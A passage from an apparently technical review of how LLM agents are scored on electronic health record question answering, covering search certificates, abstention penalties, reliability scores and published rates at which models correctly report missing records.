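PatientFlowSynth uses a program instead of a judge. Its agents label each claim with one of the four evidence states described earlier and cite the records that justify the label. For each search the task requires, the program looks for a complete-search certificate, which confirms that a single tool response contained every matching record and that the search had the required scope (the right patient, code, dates and visit). If the correct result is empty, the agent must have received it from a search with that scope.

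The main score, strict success, combines the certificate with the other requirements:

strict success = K × 1[ŷ = y] × 1[C ∈ W, C ⊆ O, C ≠ R] × Q

Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an agent has to meet all of them:

- K: the agent finished the task.
- ŷ = y: its labels match the answer key.
- C ∈ W: the cited records C are exactly one of the accepted sets W.
- C ⊆ O: every cited record appeared in a tool response.
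- C ≠ R: the agent did not simply cite the whole chart R.
- Q: every required search has a certificate.

Cuturrufo and colleagues show why citations alone cannot prove an absence. A looser version of their citation check reruns the task's search program on only the cited records and accepts them if the answer stays the same. This works for a claim that a record supports, because the citation has to include that record. But when a test is missing, an agent could cite one unrelated measurement and still pass, because the program would find no evidence in it and return the correct label, "insufficient evidence". Removing records from a chart can never disprove an absence, so the check has to cover the search itself.

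### A hint that improved the search and worsened the labels

The main experiment shows the effect of scoring only the label. Cuturrufo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on questions about a patient's most recent completed visit. The agent first had to find that visit and then the records linked to it. In FHIR, a completed Encounter has the status "finished". "Completed" is not a valid value, so a search for Encounters with that status cannot match anything.

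The researchers ran 3,600 tasks, 16 for each of 225 synthetic patients. They ran each task twice, once with the natural wording and once with a hint that gave the correct status. The chart, claim, tools and model settings were the same both times. The hint raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%, a gain of 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 12.8).

In a quarter of the pairs, the correct label for the main claim was "insufficient evidence". On these 900 tasks, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. The hint helped the agent find the visit, but the agent became worse at recognizing missing data.

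The records of its tool calls explain why. Without the hint, the agent retrieved the right visit in 661 of the 900 tasks, and with it in all 900. The published counts make it possible to separate the tasks in which the hint made this difference:

| Tasks with missing evidence | Correct labels without the hint | Correct labels with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the visit only with the hint (239) | 235 | 65 |
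| Agent found the visit both times (661) | 208 | 199 |
| All (900) | 443 | 264 |

When the agent failed to find the visit, it chose the correct label 98% of the time, because an agent that finds nothing naturally reports insufficient evidence. These failed searches produced more than half of its correct labels. With the hint, the agent had to interpret the records linked to the visit, and it was usually wrong. Of the 226 labels that changed from correct to incorrect, 170 were in cases where the agent found the visit only with the hint. When it found the visit both with and without the hint, the hint made almost no difference.

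Cuturrufo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, and they describe the pattern as an association because the tasks in which an agent finds a visit may differ from the others. Still, the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. Of the 226 lost labels, 169 changed to "supported", so the agent now claimed evidence for a diagnosis or test result that the chart did not adequately support. Another 40 changed to "refuted" on questions about vaccinations.

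With the hint, strict success on the same 900 tasks rose from 18.6% to 24.6%. The share of correct labels that also met all the other requirements rose from 38% to 84%. So the hint looks harmful if the benchmark counts only labels, but helpful if it also requires a proper search and the right citations. The stricter measure is more accurate, because the lost labels were mostly right by accident.

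### Which models the hint helped

The researchers repeated the experiment on 48 new patients, with two runs per task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They also ran smaller comparisons on three models from other developers.

| Model and number of patients | Strict success without the hint | With the hint | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (48) | 37.8% | 48.9% | +11.1 (6.8 to 15.4) |
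| GPT-5.6 Terra (48) | 35.9% | 80.4% | +44.5 (41.2 to 47.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (24) | 8.9% | 10.3% | +1.4 (−1.3 to 4.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (48) | 64.1% | 65.6% | +1.6 (−2.3 to 5.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (48) | 18.2% | 14.6% | −3.7 (−9.4 to 2.1) |

Both GPT models again labeled fewer missing-evidence cases correctly with the hint, by 13 to 30 percentage points depending on the model and run. With the hint, Terra found the visit in all 384 tasks, up from 186, but its correct labels fell from 283 to 180. Without the hint, it had missed the visit in 198 tasks and still labeled 188 of them correctly.

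For the other three models, the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen had little room to improve because it already found the visit in more than 99% of tasks without help. Its agreement on missing evidence fell by only 1 point, compared with 20 for Luna on the same patients. This fits the explanation that the lost labels came from newly successful searches.

A hint can also directly make interpretation worse. In a separate test, the researchers compared true, relevant notes about FHIR with irrelevant notes of equal length. One relevant note listed the statuses that make a laboratory result usable but did not mention that the result also needs a value. In 32 missing-evidence cases, Luna wrongly labeled the claim as supported 15 times with this note and 3 times with the irrelevant one. Averaged over all four notes and both GPT models, relevant notes still raised strict success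 by 6.8 points.

### What full rules can fix

Cuturrufo and colleagues used edited charts from 74 real MIMIC patients to test interpretation without the search trap. The agents did not need to look up a visit, and their instructions stated every search and citation requirement. Half of the runs also included the full rules for how each status affects the label.

| Result | Luna without the rules | Luna with the rules | Terra without the rules | Terra with the rules |
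|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 62.7% | 97.1% | 62.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct labels on missing evidence | 1 of 148 | 148 of 148 | 0 of 148 | 148 of 148 |

The agents passed the search check in 1,775 of the 1,776 runs that required one, so failed searches cannot explain the scores of 1 and 0. Without the rules, the agents found the relevant records but reached a conclusion that differed from the benchmark's.

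These may not all be errors, since the rules are the benchmark's own policy. A score close to zero on one label suggests that the agents consistently understood it differently. But the two clinicians who labeled 24 charts agreed with the benchmark on every missing-evidence case. When they later reviewed 24 answers from the models, both rejected the same five labels, including three on missing evidence. The rules therefore seem reasonable, but a wrong label from an agent that has not seen them does not prove that it failed to recognize absence. The perfect scores show only that the models can follow rules they are given.

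### The cost of demanding proof

A strict check also fails agents for valid searches. In the hemoglobin example described earlier, the agent labeled both claims correctly but searched for all of the patient's hemoglobin results, while the key required a search limited to one visit and date. The broader search included everything the narrower one would have found, so it was also a valid way to establish that the visit has no usable result. The agent would have failed anyway because its citations were incomplete.

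Such rejections were common enough to distort the main finding. When the researchers accepted searches they had verified as equivalent, the hint's benefit for Luna grew from 10.6 to 17.7 points in the first experiment and from 11.1 to 23.6 in the second, while its benefit for Terra stayed at about 44. A rigid search check can therefore change the measured improvement by different amounts for different models.

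On longer tasks, the search check can determine most of the score. In a partial test with six patients, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 59 of 88 questions correctly without the hint, but 54 of those 59 answers failed the search check. The model may have answered from incomplete searches, or it may have searched well in a way the benchmark did not recognize, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

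The certificate also requires all matches to appear in a single response, so an agent that reads every page of a long result still fails. This did not matter in PatientFlowSynth, where counting complete sets of pages together added no successes. It could matter much more on FHIR-AgentBench, where the average patient has about 9,000 resources.

The citation rule is the least realistic requirement. The agent must cite the visit that defines the search as well as the clinical records. The two clinicians agreed with nearly all of the benchmark's labels, but neither cited the visit in any of the 24 cases, so both would have failed every case. In a test where the models received complete search results and full rules, Terra labeled all 384 cases correctly but passed the citation rule in only 56, because it left out the visit in all the others.

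Accepting any search or set of pages that covers the required scope would keep the benefit of the certificate with fewer drawbacks. The answer need not cite the visit if the search already identifies it. Benchmarks should score labels, searches and citations separately for each type of case, as Cuturrufo and colleagues recommend. EHR-RobustGym already accepts equivalent queries and step-by-step searches, but it needs a language model to recognize them, which is less rigid than a program but can make mistakes.

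The test suggested earlier for the answer key, running a query for many patients, also works on the agent's own queries. If a query finds nothing for any patient, its empty result is not evidence that a particular patient has no matching record. This test would probably have exposed the ostomy and respiratory rate errors, because the agents searched for a name and a code that the data do not use where they looked. It would miss a wrong date filter, which can work for some patients and fail for others.

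### Checking the evidence before the agent stops

The same idea can prevent false reports of absence instead of just penalizing them. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes letting an agent finish only after a program has verified its evidence. The system keeps a receipt for every tool call, recording the request, the response, whether the call succeeded and what it covered. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each part of its answer to particular receipts and specifies how to calculate the answer from them. The program checks these receipts against the task's list of requirements and repeats the calculation. If anything is missing or out of scope, the agent has to continue.

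One of the permitted calculations handles missing data by letting the agent abstain if all the values are null. The program would reject a certificate based on a failed call or on the wrong patient or dates.

Liu tested the method on artificial tasks outside medicine, one sixth of which involved missing data. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, agents under an existing control system stopped with an unsupported answer 40 times, while agents under the new method never did. The new method's agents also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92, so the stricter rule did not simply make them give up. Each run took an average of 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens, which cost an extra quarter of a cent. In a separate test with planted faults, the new method made no unsafe stops in 288 cases and the comparison system made 252, but Liu had designed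 those faults to match the program's checks.

The guarantee depends on the list of requirements being right. If the list for the ostomy question requires a search of Observations, the program will reject the agent's 0 and make it search again, but if the person who wrote the list, like the agent, expected to find ostomy output among the Procedures, the program will certify the 0. A benchmark builder can avoid this by deriving the list from questions with known answers, but a hospital using the method on new questions has no such answers.

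## Combining answered and empty questions in one score

Most benchmarks report a single headline number, the share of questions answered correctly. When many questions have an empty answer, a program can get many right by replying "nothing found" to every question without searching the record. On FHIR-AgentBench, where 701 of the 2,931 questions have an empty answer, this program would get 24% right. The table lists it alongside the five agent designs that Lee and colleagues tested with OpenAI's o4-mini.

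| Agent | Answer correctness |
|---|---|
| Several turns, retriever | 20% |
| One turn, retriever | 22% |
| **Always "nothing found", no search** | **24%** |
| One turn, writes its own FHIR queries | 25% |
| One turn, retriever and code | 33% |
| Several turns, retriever and code | 50% |

The 24% is calculated from the published counts rather than measured in a test. The calculation assumes that the judge accepts "nothing found" for every empty key, including those that store 0 or "no", and rejects it for every other question. The same program would score 26% on the validation questions that Knorr and colleagues used. Its retrieval precision would be 1.00, as shown earlier.

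The result extends beyond o4-mini. Lee and colleagues tested four models with the retriever but no code tool, in single-turn and multi-turn settings, and all eight combinations scored between 16% and 23%. The agent that scored 22% did worse than a program with no access to the record, though a reader who saw only its score would assume it was weak but useful for about a fifth of questions.

Scoring by plain accuracy also encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason language models keep producing confident falsehoods. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong. A wrong answer and "I don't know" then both earn 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower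 it. For questions about a patient record, "nothing found" can itself be a guess with a fairly good chance of being right.

### The reliability score

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, proposed a score that makes wrong answers costly. TrustSQL tests systems that translate questions into SQL, and half of its test questions are unanswerable. The EHRSQL 2024 competition used the same score:

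| Question | What the system does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Answerable | Abstains | 0 |
| Answerable | Answers wrongly | −c |
| Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Answers | −c |

The benchmark builder chooses the penalty *c*. The reliability score is the average number of points per question, as a percentage:

RS(c) = 100% × (A + U − c × W) / N

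Here *A* is the number of correct answers, *U* the number of correct abstentions, *W* the number of wrong answers of either kind, and *N* the number of questions.

Consider three invented systems on a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions:

| | Bold | Cautious | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right / wrong / declined | 70 / 10 / 0 | 68 / 2 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 80 |
| Unanswerable: declined / answered | 15 / 5 | 19 / 1 | 20 / 0 |
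| RS(0) | 85% | 87% | 20% |
| RS(10) | −65% | 57% | 20% |

The bold system answers slightly more of the answerable questions correctly, so it would score higher on an ordinary benchmark. But it gives 15 wrong answers in total and so loses 150 points at *c* = 10, while the cautious system gives only three wrong answers.

A system's published RS(0) and RS(10) are enough to calculate W, its number of wrong answers to N questions: W/N = (RS(0) − RS(10)) / 1000%, with both scores in percent. In the EHRSQL 2024 competition, the winning team had an RS(0) of 88.17% and an RS(10) of 81.32%. It therefore gave 8 wrong answers to 1,167 questions and declined 130 of the 934 answerable ones. The team in seventh place gave only 20 wrong answers but declined 526 answerable questions, more than half. Readers can't tell from its RS(10) of 36% alone whether it lost points mainly by answering wrongly or by declining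 answerable questions.

In TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues call a system deployable if it scores above 0, because its benefits outweigh its risks. A program that always abstains meets that standard, since it scores 50% on TrustSQL and 20% in the competition at every penalty. They accept that such a program defeats the purpose of the task, but argue that it may still be safer than one that always answers. That may be true, but a score above 0 is not enough to show that a system is useful.

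Constant abstention is a better baseline, and few systems beat it. Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods on four sets of questions. At *c* = 10, only two of the 56 results were above the 50% that constant abstention would score. One of those, at 50.1%, came from a system that answered a single question correctly and declined all the others.

### Whether "nothing found" is an answer

The reliability score was designed for SQL, where a system either submits a query or abstains. A query that correctly returns nothing counts as an answer, so abstaining on an empty-answer question earns 0. Qiao and colleagues instead give that abstention full credit if the agent has the evidence.

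An agent that replies in words doesn't submit a query as its answer, so a builder who wants to use the reliability score has to decide whether "nothing found" counts as an answer or an abstention. The choice matters most when the reply is false, because a false reply receives a penalty of *c* if it counts as an answer and no penalty if it counts as an abstention.

On FHIR-AgentBench, a program that always says "nothing found" would score 24% at every penalty *c* if its reply earned credit on empty-answer questions and counted as an abstention with no penalty on the rest. If the reply counted as an answer on every question, the program would score −52% at *c* = 1.

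The second rule is better for patient records, because a clinician may act on a report that a patient has no recorded allergy or no recent insulin dose. "I cannot answer" gives the clinician nothing to act on, so it can remain an abstention. The points would then be:

| Reply | The record holds the answer | No record matches | The database does not cover the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specific answer | 1 | Not possible | Not possible |
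| Wrong or fabricated answer | −c | −c | −c |
| "No record found" | −c | 1 | 0 |
| "I cannot answer from this database" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring "no record found" as 0 on an uncovered topic is a compromise, because the reply is literally true but implies that the database would have shown a cost or an appointment if there had been one. A builder can also give the point for a correct "no record found" only if the agent made a proper search. The constant program would then earn no credit.

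### Choosing the penalty

Lee and colleagues define *c* as the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The penalty can also be expressed as the confidence a system needs before it should answer. If *p* is the chance that its answer is right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. When abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty | Confidence needed |
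|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 1,167 | 99.9% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It lists the penalty for a wrong answer at the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.

The reliability score raises the threshold because it gives a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question. If *q* is the probability that the question is unanswerable, the system should answer only if p > (c + q) / (1 + c). At *c* = 10 the increase is small. At *c* = 0 the condition becomes p > q, so abstaining can have the higher expected score even when wrong answers carry no penalty.

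Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it could cause, but that harm varies with the question, as the earlier vaccine and allergy examples showed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore treats such a penalty as impractical and recommends stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. This is fairer, since a system cannot account for a risk it has no information about. It may not change behavior much, however, because the required confidence had little effect on the small models in Moon's study.

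The choice of penalty can also change the ranking. In EHRSQL 2024, the teams in fifth, sixth and seventh place gave 29, 27 and 20 wrong answers. At any penalty above about 12, the sixth team would have overtaken the fifth, and above about 20, the seventh would also have overtaken the fifth. Lee and colleagues also report scores with *c* equal to the number of questions, so that one mistake outweighs all the correct responses. With 8 mistakes, the winner scores −712%. Scores at this penalty reflect little more than the number of wrong answers, which is much easier to understand when reported directly.

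A large penalty also magnifies mistakes by an LLM judge. In the check of 500 verdicts on FHIR-AgentBench, the judge rejected 9 replies that a person would have accepted. With plain accuracy, these errors lower the score on that sample by 1.8 percentage points. At *c* = 10, each one changes a reply's score from +1 to −10, so together they lower the sample's score by 19.8 points. The judge also wrongly accepted 8 replies, which raises the score by 17.6 points at the same penalty. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in this sample, but they may not for a particular agent. EHRSQL 2024 avoided the problem because a program compared the query results. With an LLM judge, a penalty of 1 to 3 is easier to defend, unless people check every reply that the judge marks wrong.

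### How the share of empty questions moves the total

Plain accuracy is a weighted average. If *s* is the share of empty-answer questions, *e* the agent's success rate on them, and *a* its success rate on the rest, then:

total = s × e + (1 − s) × a

The builder sets *s*, often without meaning to, and this can decide which agent looks better. Two of the designs in the first table are an example:

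| | Writes its own FHIR queries, one turn | Retriever, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Empty-answer questions | 40.9% | 9.3% |
| Total with 24% empty | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Total with 5% empty | 21.3% | 22.7% |

The agent with the retriever answers more of the questions that have an answer, but its combined score is lower because it rarely recognizes empty questions. It would have the higher score if fewer than 9% of the questions were empty.

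When very few questions are unanswerable, abstention barely affects the combined score. *SanSi* (2026) describes a small decision model and a test in which 3.8% of the items are unanswerable. The researchers varied how confident a model had to be before its reply counted as a definite answer. This changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points and left the ranking the same, although the rate of definite answers to unanswerable items changed more.

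The reliability score has the same weakness. Suppose the cautious system above keeps its success rates on a test where half of the questions are unanswerable instead of a fifth. Its RS(10) falls from 57% to 52.5%, while the score for always abstaining rises from 20% to 50%, so the system's lead shrinks from 37 points to 2.5. Scores from TrustSQL and EHRSQL 2024 are therefore not comparable, even at the same penalty.

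No share is correct in general, and a hospital's questions may have a very different mix from a benchmark's. If a benchmark publishes *e* and *a* separately, the hospital can put its own share into the formula.

### Separate rates, F1 and pairs

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) separately reports the share of answerable questions that a model answers correctly and the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstains. Neither rate depends on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains. Qiao and colleagues also report separate rates for supported and unsupported questions in EHR-RobustGym. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 62.5% of supported and 26.3% of unsupported questions, while a small Llama model that they had trained on the benchmark's own tasks succeeded on 49.1% and 39.7%. A single average would hide this difference, because it is 44.4% for both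 models.

One way to combine the two rates is the harmonic mean, which *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in models that read images, uses as its main measure on two benchmarks:

harmonic mean = 2 × a × e / (a + e)

The harmonic mean is 37.0% for Claude and 43.9% for the Llama model, because a low rate on either answered or empty questions lowers the result. A program that always abstains scores 0. But the harmonic mean treats a declined question and a wrong answer alike, even though a wrong answer is worse.

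Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention recall and abstention precision. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are correct. The table applies these measures to the three invented systems.

| Measure | Bold | Cautious | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on answerable questions | 87.5% | 85% | 0% |
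| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Harmonic mean of the two rates | 81% | 90% | 0% |
| Abstention F1 | 86% | 78% | 33% |
| Reliability score, c = 1 | 70% | 84% | 20% |
| Reliability score, c = 10 | −65% | 57% | 20% |

The bold system scores higher only on abstention F1 and the rate on answerable questions. Abstention F1 depends only on which questions a system declines, so the cautious system loses points for declining ten answerable questions, while the bold system loses none for answering ten such questions wrongly. The metric is useful for diagnosing over-abstention but unsuitable as a headline score.

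*A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) describes c@1, an older measure that doesn't require choosing a penalty. It credits each unanswered question at the system's overall rate of correct answers. On the 80 answerable questions, the bold system scores 87.5%. The cautious system scores 95.6%, with 85% from its correct answers and 10.6 points from the ten questions it declined. A system that always abstains scores zero. But c@1 doesn't distinguish questions a system should decline from questions it should answer, so it doesn't suit a test that mixes them.

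A benchmark with paired questions can require a system to get both right to earn credit. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models withhold an answer to questions about images when, for example, the correct option is missing. *Dr. No* uses this benchmark and counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the original question and abstains on the altered one. This measure is called dual accuracy, but *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* uses the same name for its two separate rates.

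Pair scoring is the strictest test of whether an agent can tell a supported question from an unsupported one. An agent that always answers scores 0, as does one that always reports absence. Separate success rates for the two kinds of question do not determine the pair score. In EHR-RobustGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 83.4% of supported and 58.4% of unsupported questions, so its pair score could be anywhere from 41.8% to 58.4%, depending on how often its failures fell on the same pairs.

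The method requires paired questions, which FHIR-AgentBench lacks, and an error in one question's answer key invalidates the score for the whole pair. It also gives the same score of 0 to an agent that declined to answer the supported question and to one that invented a dose for the unsupported question.

### The case for a single number

A competition needs one number to choose a winner, and developers tend to work on whatever the headline score measures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that extra tests for false answers achieve little while the main scores still reward guessing. Penalizing wrong answers in the headline score changes that incentive. The benchmark's builder must also state how bad a wrong answer is, whereas plain accuracy implicitly sets the penalty to 0.

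However, any single score depends on the penalty and the mix of questions, neither of which is a property of the agent. It also combines errors that need different remedies. For example, an agent that invents doses and one that searches with the wrong code could both score 40%.

A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by publishing the counts behind its headline score. For questions with an answer, these are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers, false absence reports and abstentions. For empty-answer questions, they are the numbers of correct absence reports, fabricated answers and abstentions, with the correct reports split by whether the agent's search supported them. Unanswerable questions need a separate row. With these counts, a hospital that considers a fabricated dose 20 times as harmful as a missing answer can recalculate the ranking. The same table should include a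 program that always returns "nothing found" and one that always abstains, since both take almost no compute to run.

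## How often agents correctly report that the database holds no match

When the record holds no match, most benchmarks report only how often agents were right, and few publish full counts of what the agents replied. On structured records, the rates of correct replies range from almost zero to about 80%, depending on the model, the agent's tools and what is missing. The models below were all available by August 2026, so newer ones may do better.

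### One model, five agent designs

For one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, Lee and colleagues break down their 2025 FHIR-AgentBench results by the type of record each question needs. On questions with an empty key, the model scored between 9% and 74%, depending on the design of the agent. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Agent design | How it works | Empty-answer questions | Questions with an answer |
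|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns, retriever | Fetches all records of a type, repeatedly, and reads them itself | 9% | 23% |
| One turn, retriever | Fetches once and reads the result | 23% | 21% |
| One turn, own FHIR queries | Writes a search with its own filters | 41% | 20% |
| One turn, retriever and code | Fetches once, then analyzes the records in Python | 55% | 26% |
| Several turns, retriever and code | Fetches and runs Python repeatedly | 74% | 43% |

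Code made the largest difference, raising the score from 23% to 55% for agents with one turn and from 9% to 74% for agents with several.

A likely reason is the amount of text. Lee and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens, enough for only about 100 of the average patient's 9,000 resources. If an agent without code fetches all of a patient's Observations, it can probably read only a fraction of them, while a Python program can check every one.

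The results on other questions support this explanation. Without code, the multi-turn agent correctly answered 97% of questions about Conditions and 92% about Procedures, but only 0.7% about Observations. Many of the empty-answer questions presumably concern Observations. If so, the 9% is a poor measure of how well o4-mini recognizes that no record matches when it can see the data.

Extra turns helped only the agent with code. Without code, they lowered the score from 23% to 9%, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why. Repeated fetching may have filled the agent's limited context with irrelevant records. The agents with several turns also had to put their conclusion after the phrase "The final answer is:" so that the software could process it, and some replies may have failed because they omitted the phrase.

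The agent that wrote its own queries had an easier task in one respect, because a search with no matches returns a short, empty Bundle. But its average recall on questions about Observations was only 9%, so some of its correct reports that no record matched probably came from failed searches on questions whose answer key happened to be empty.

These rates do not measure how often o4-mini fabricated an answer. A miss can be an invented date, a vague refusal that the judge rejected, or no reply at all, because faulty code sometimes left an agent without an answer. The share of empty-answer questions with a fabricated answer could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 26% for the best design and from 0% to 91% for the worst.

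### Supported and unsupported questions compared

EHR-RobustGym pairs supported questions with unsupported ones, for which a NULL reply passes only if the agent's searches back it up. In September 2026, Qiao and colleagues reported that seven models averaged 62.2% success on the supported questions and 37.9% on the unsupported ones. The table shows the five strongest models on supported questions.

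| Model | Supported, all | Unsupported, all | Supported, single patient | Unsupported, single patient | Replied something other than NULL (unsupported, single patient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 94.8% | 78.6% | 14–21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 17–35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 93.7% | 56.3% | 30–44% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 97.2% | 59.5% | 40% |
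| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 76.2% | 35.7% | 59–64% |

The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini at its default, but switched off thinking mode for DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude, so the results do not show how the models rank at their best.

The rule against reporting on groups of fewer than five does not explain the gap between supported and unsupported questions. On single-patient questions, where the rule does not apply, the seven models averaged 76.8% on supported questions and 49.5% on unsupported ones, a slightly larger gap. But the rule does affect individual scores. On unsupported group questions, GPT-5.4 succeeded 72% of the time when no patients or other units qualified, but only 22% when one to four did.

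The last column is the closest available estimate of fabricated answers. Qiao and colleagues do not report NULL replies separately for single patients, but a range can be calculated from their published figures. GPT-5.4 failed 174 of the 504 unsupported single-patient questions, and it gave 87 NULL replies without sufficient evidence across the whole test. The number of single-patient failures that were not NULL replies is therefore between 87 (17% of the questions), if all the NULL replies were about single patients, and 174 (35%), if none were. Most of these failures were probably specific answers, although the column also includes runs that ended without a valid reply.

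For Kimi, the two limits are almost the same because nearly all of its NULL replies had sufficient evidence. It could evidently establish an absence, but on 40% of these questions it did not report one. GPT-5.4 failed 42.4% of all unsupported questions without any error in running its queries or code, compared with 20.2% of supported ones, so broken tools do not explain such failures either, at least for this model.

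GPT-5.4's 56% is not comparable to the 74% that o4-mini reached on FHIR-AgentBench, because FHIR-AgentBench accepts a report of absence without checking the agent's search, and its empty questions were not designed to resemble answerable ones. Only a test of both models on the same questions would show which is better at recognizing missing data.

### Near misses are the hardest

GPT-5.4's results differ greatly by what the record lacks:

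| What the record lacks | Supported counterpart | Unsupported question | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required value (value level) | 78.3% | 65.8% | 12.5 |
| Any entry for the event (record level) | 73.5% | 58.3% | 15.2 |
| A combination of entries that meets the conditions (query level) | 83.0% | 43.2% | 39.8 |

GPT-5.4 did best on the supported counterparts of the query-level questions, so difficult searches do not explain its low score on the unsupported ones. On unsupported questions, all seven models did worst at the query level. The order of the other two levels varied by model. DeepSeek scored 66.1% when the entry was missing and 52.1% when the value was missing, while Kimi scored 41.7% and 48.5%.

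A likely explanation is that a near miss leaves a plausible answer within reach. If a patient never had insulin, there is no dose to report, but if the patient had insulin an hour too early, the agent sees a real dose and only has to overlook the time. Qiao and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 failed on the three question pairs introduced earlier. Each time, it had retrieved the records it needed:

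- Asked when a heart test was documented for the second time, it gave the date of the only test. The test was second on a list of different procedures, and GPT-5.4 took this position for a second occurrence.
- Asked about the dose in the second insulin entry, which staff had marked as not given, it skipped that entry and reported 2 units from the third.
- Asked for a potassium result from the first hospital stay, which the question wrongly linked to atrial fibrillation, it reported 4.3 mEq/L from the second stay.

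In the potassium case, GPT-5.4 wrote in its explanation that the first stay had no such diagnosis and named the stay it had used instead. A clinician could spot the substitution only by reading the explanation as well as the value. A builder may want to score such replies separately from answers that don't mention the mismatch. The researchers chose the three cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is.

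### The same question four times

Qiao and colleagues also gave the agents every question four times. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the questions but all four times on only 44.5%, so its success varied from run to run on about 38% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, succeeding at least once on 83.9% and all four times on 58.3%.

These figures combine supported and unsupported questions, so they do not show how stable the reports of absence alone were. The settings also differed slightly. Gemini ran twice with no added randomness and twice with some, while GPT-5.4 always used its default. Still, a single run is weak evidence about any particular question, so a builder who wants to know which kinds of absence an agent can handle should run each question several times.

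### Questions that the database does not cover

Unanswerable questions test whether a model knows what the database contains, rather than whether it can search one patient's record. Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *M3*, describe software that lets a language model query MIMIC-IV. They tested it on a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions from EHRSQL 2024, using gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model that ran on a laptop. At least two people judged each reply. The model abstained on 69 questions (95% confidence interval 59% to 77%). The other 31 replies fell into three groups:

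| Reply | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real data under the wrong name | 12 | Asked for invoice numbers, the model returned the database's internal event numbers and labeled them as invoice numbers |
| General medical knowledge | 15 | A summary of the side effects of propofol, an anesthetic |
| Other | 4 | A request for clarification, or a misread question |

The 12 mislabeled answers are the most dangerous because they look like findings from the record. The general-knowledge replies may be accurate and make no claim about a patient, but they count as errors because the model did not abstain. A request for clarification also counts as an error here, although some clinicians might prefer it to a refusal.

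On 100 answerable questions, gpt-oss-20B was right on 93 and wrong on 7. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 94, but the researchers did not test it on unanswerable questions, so this result does not show how well it abstains.

Under the test set's own scoring, with the competition's mix of 80% answerable and 20% unanswerable questions, gpt-oss-20B would have a reliability score of about 88% with no penalty for wrong answers, the same as the winning team in 2024. At a penalty of 10, the winner still scored 81%, while gpt-oss-20B would score about −30%, or 3% if the general-knowledge replies counted as abstentions. The comparison is rough because it extrapolates from two small samples and people judged the replies instead of a program. But the difference is large, and it comes from questions on which the model should have abstained or checked its query.

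A second model could catch such errors before anyone sees the result. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests this by pairing each of 4,200 questions about three hospital databases with an SQL query that another system has written. The checking model has to keep a correct query, repair a faulty one, label the question as ambiguous, or label it as unanswerable. Each of these four responses is correct for a quarter of the items.

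The researchers compared several methods. In the one-step method, the model receives the question, the query and the query's output together and decides what to do. In the two-step method, the model first classifies the question as answerable or not, without the query, and checks the query only if it classified the question as answerable. A combined method gives the one-step model this classification as a hint.

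| Model and method | Unanswerable questions recognized | Ambiguous questions recognized | Correct queries preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one step | 70.7% | 31.6% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two steps | 93.0% | 36.4% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 86.6% | 39.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, one step | 64.6% | 44.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, two steps | 88.4% | 73.7% | 82.4% |
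| GPT-5 mini, combined | 88.0% | 75.8% | 88.4% |

Classifying questions first catches many more unanswerable ones but also rejects more answerable ones. With two steps, Gemini rejected 19% of the answerable questions that already had a correct query, compared with 0.5% in one step. The combined method keeps most of the improvement in catching unanswerable questions and discards fewer correct queries.

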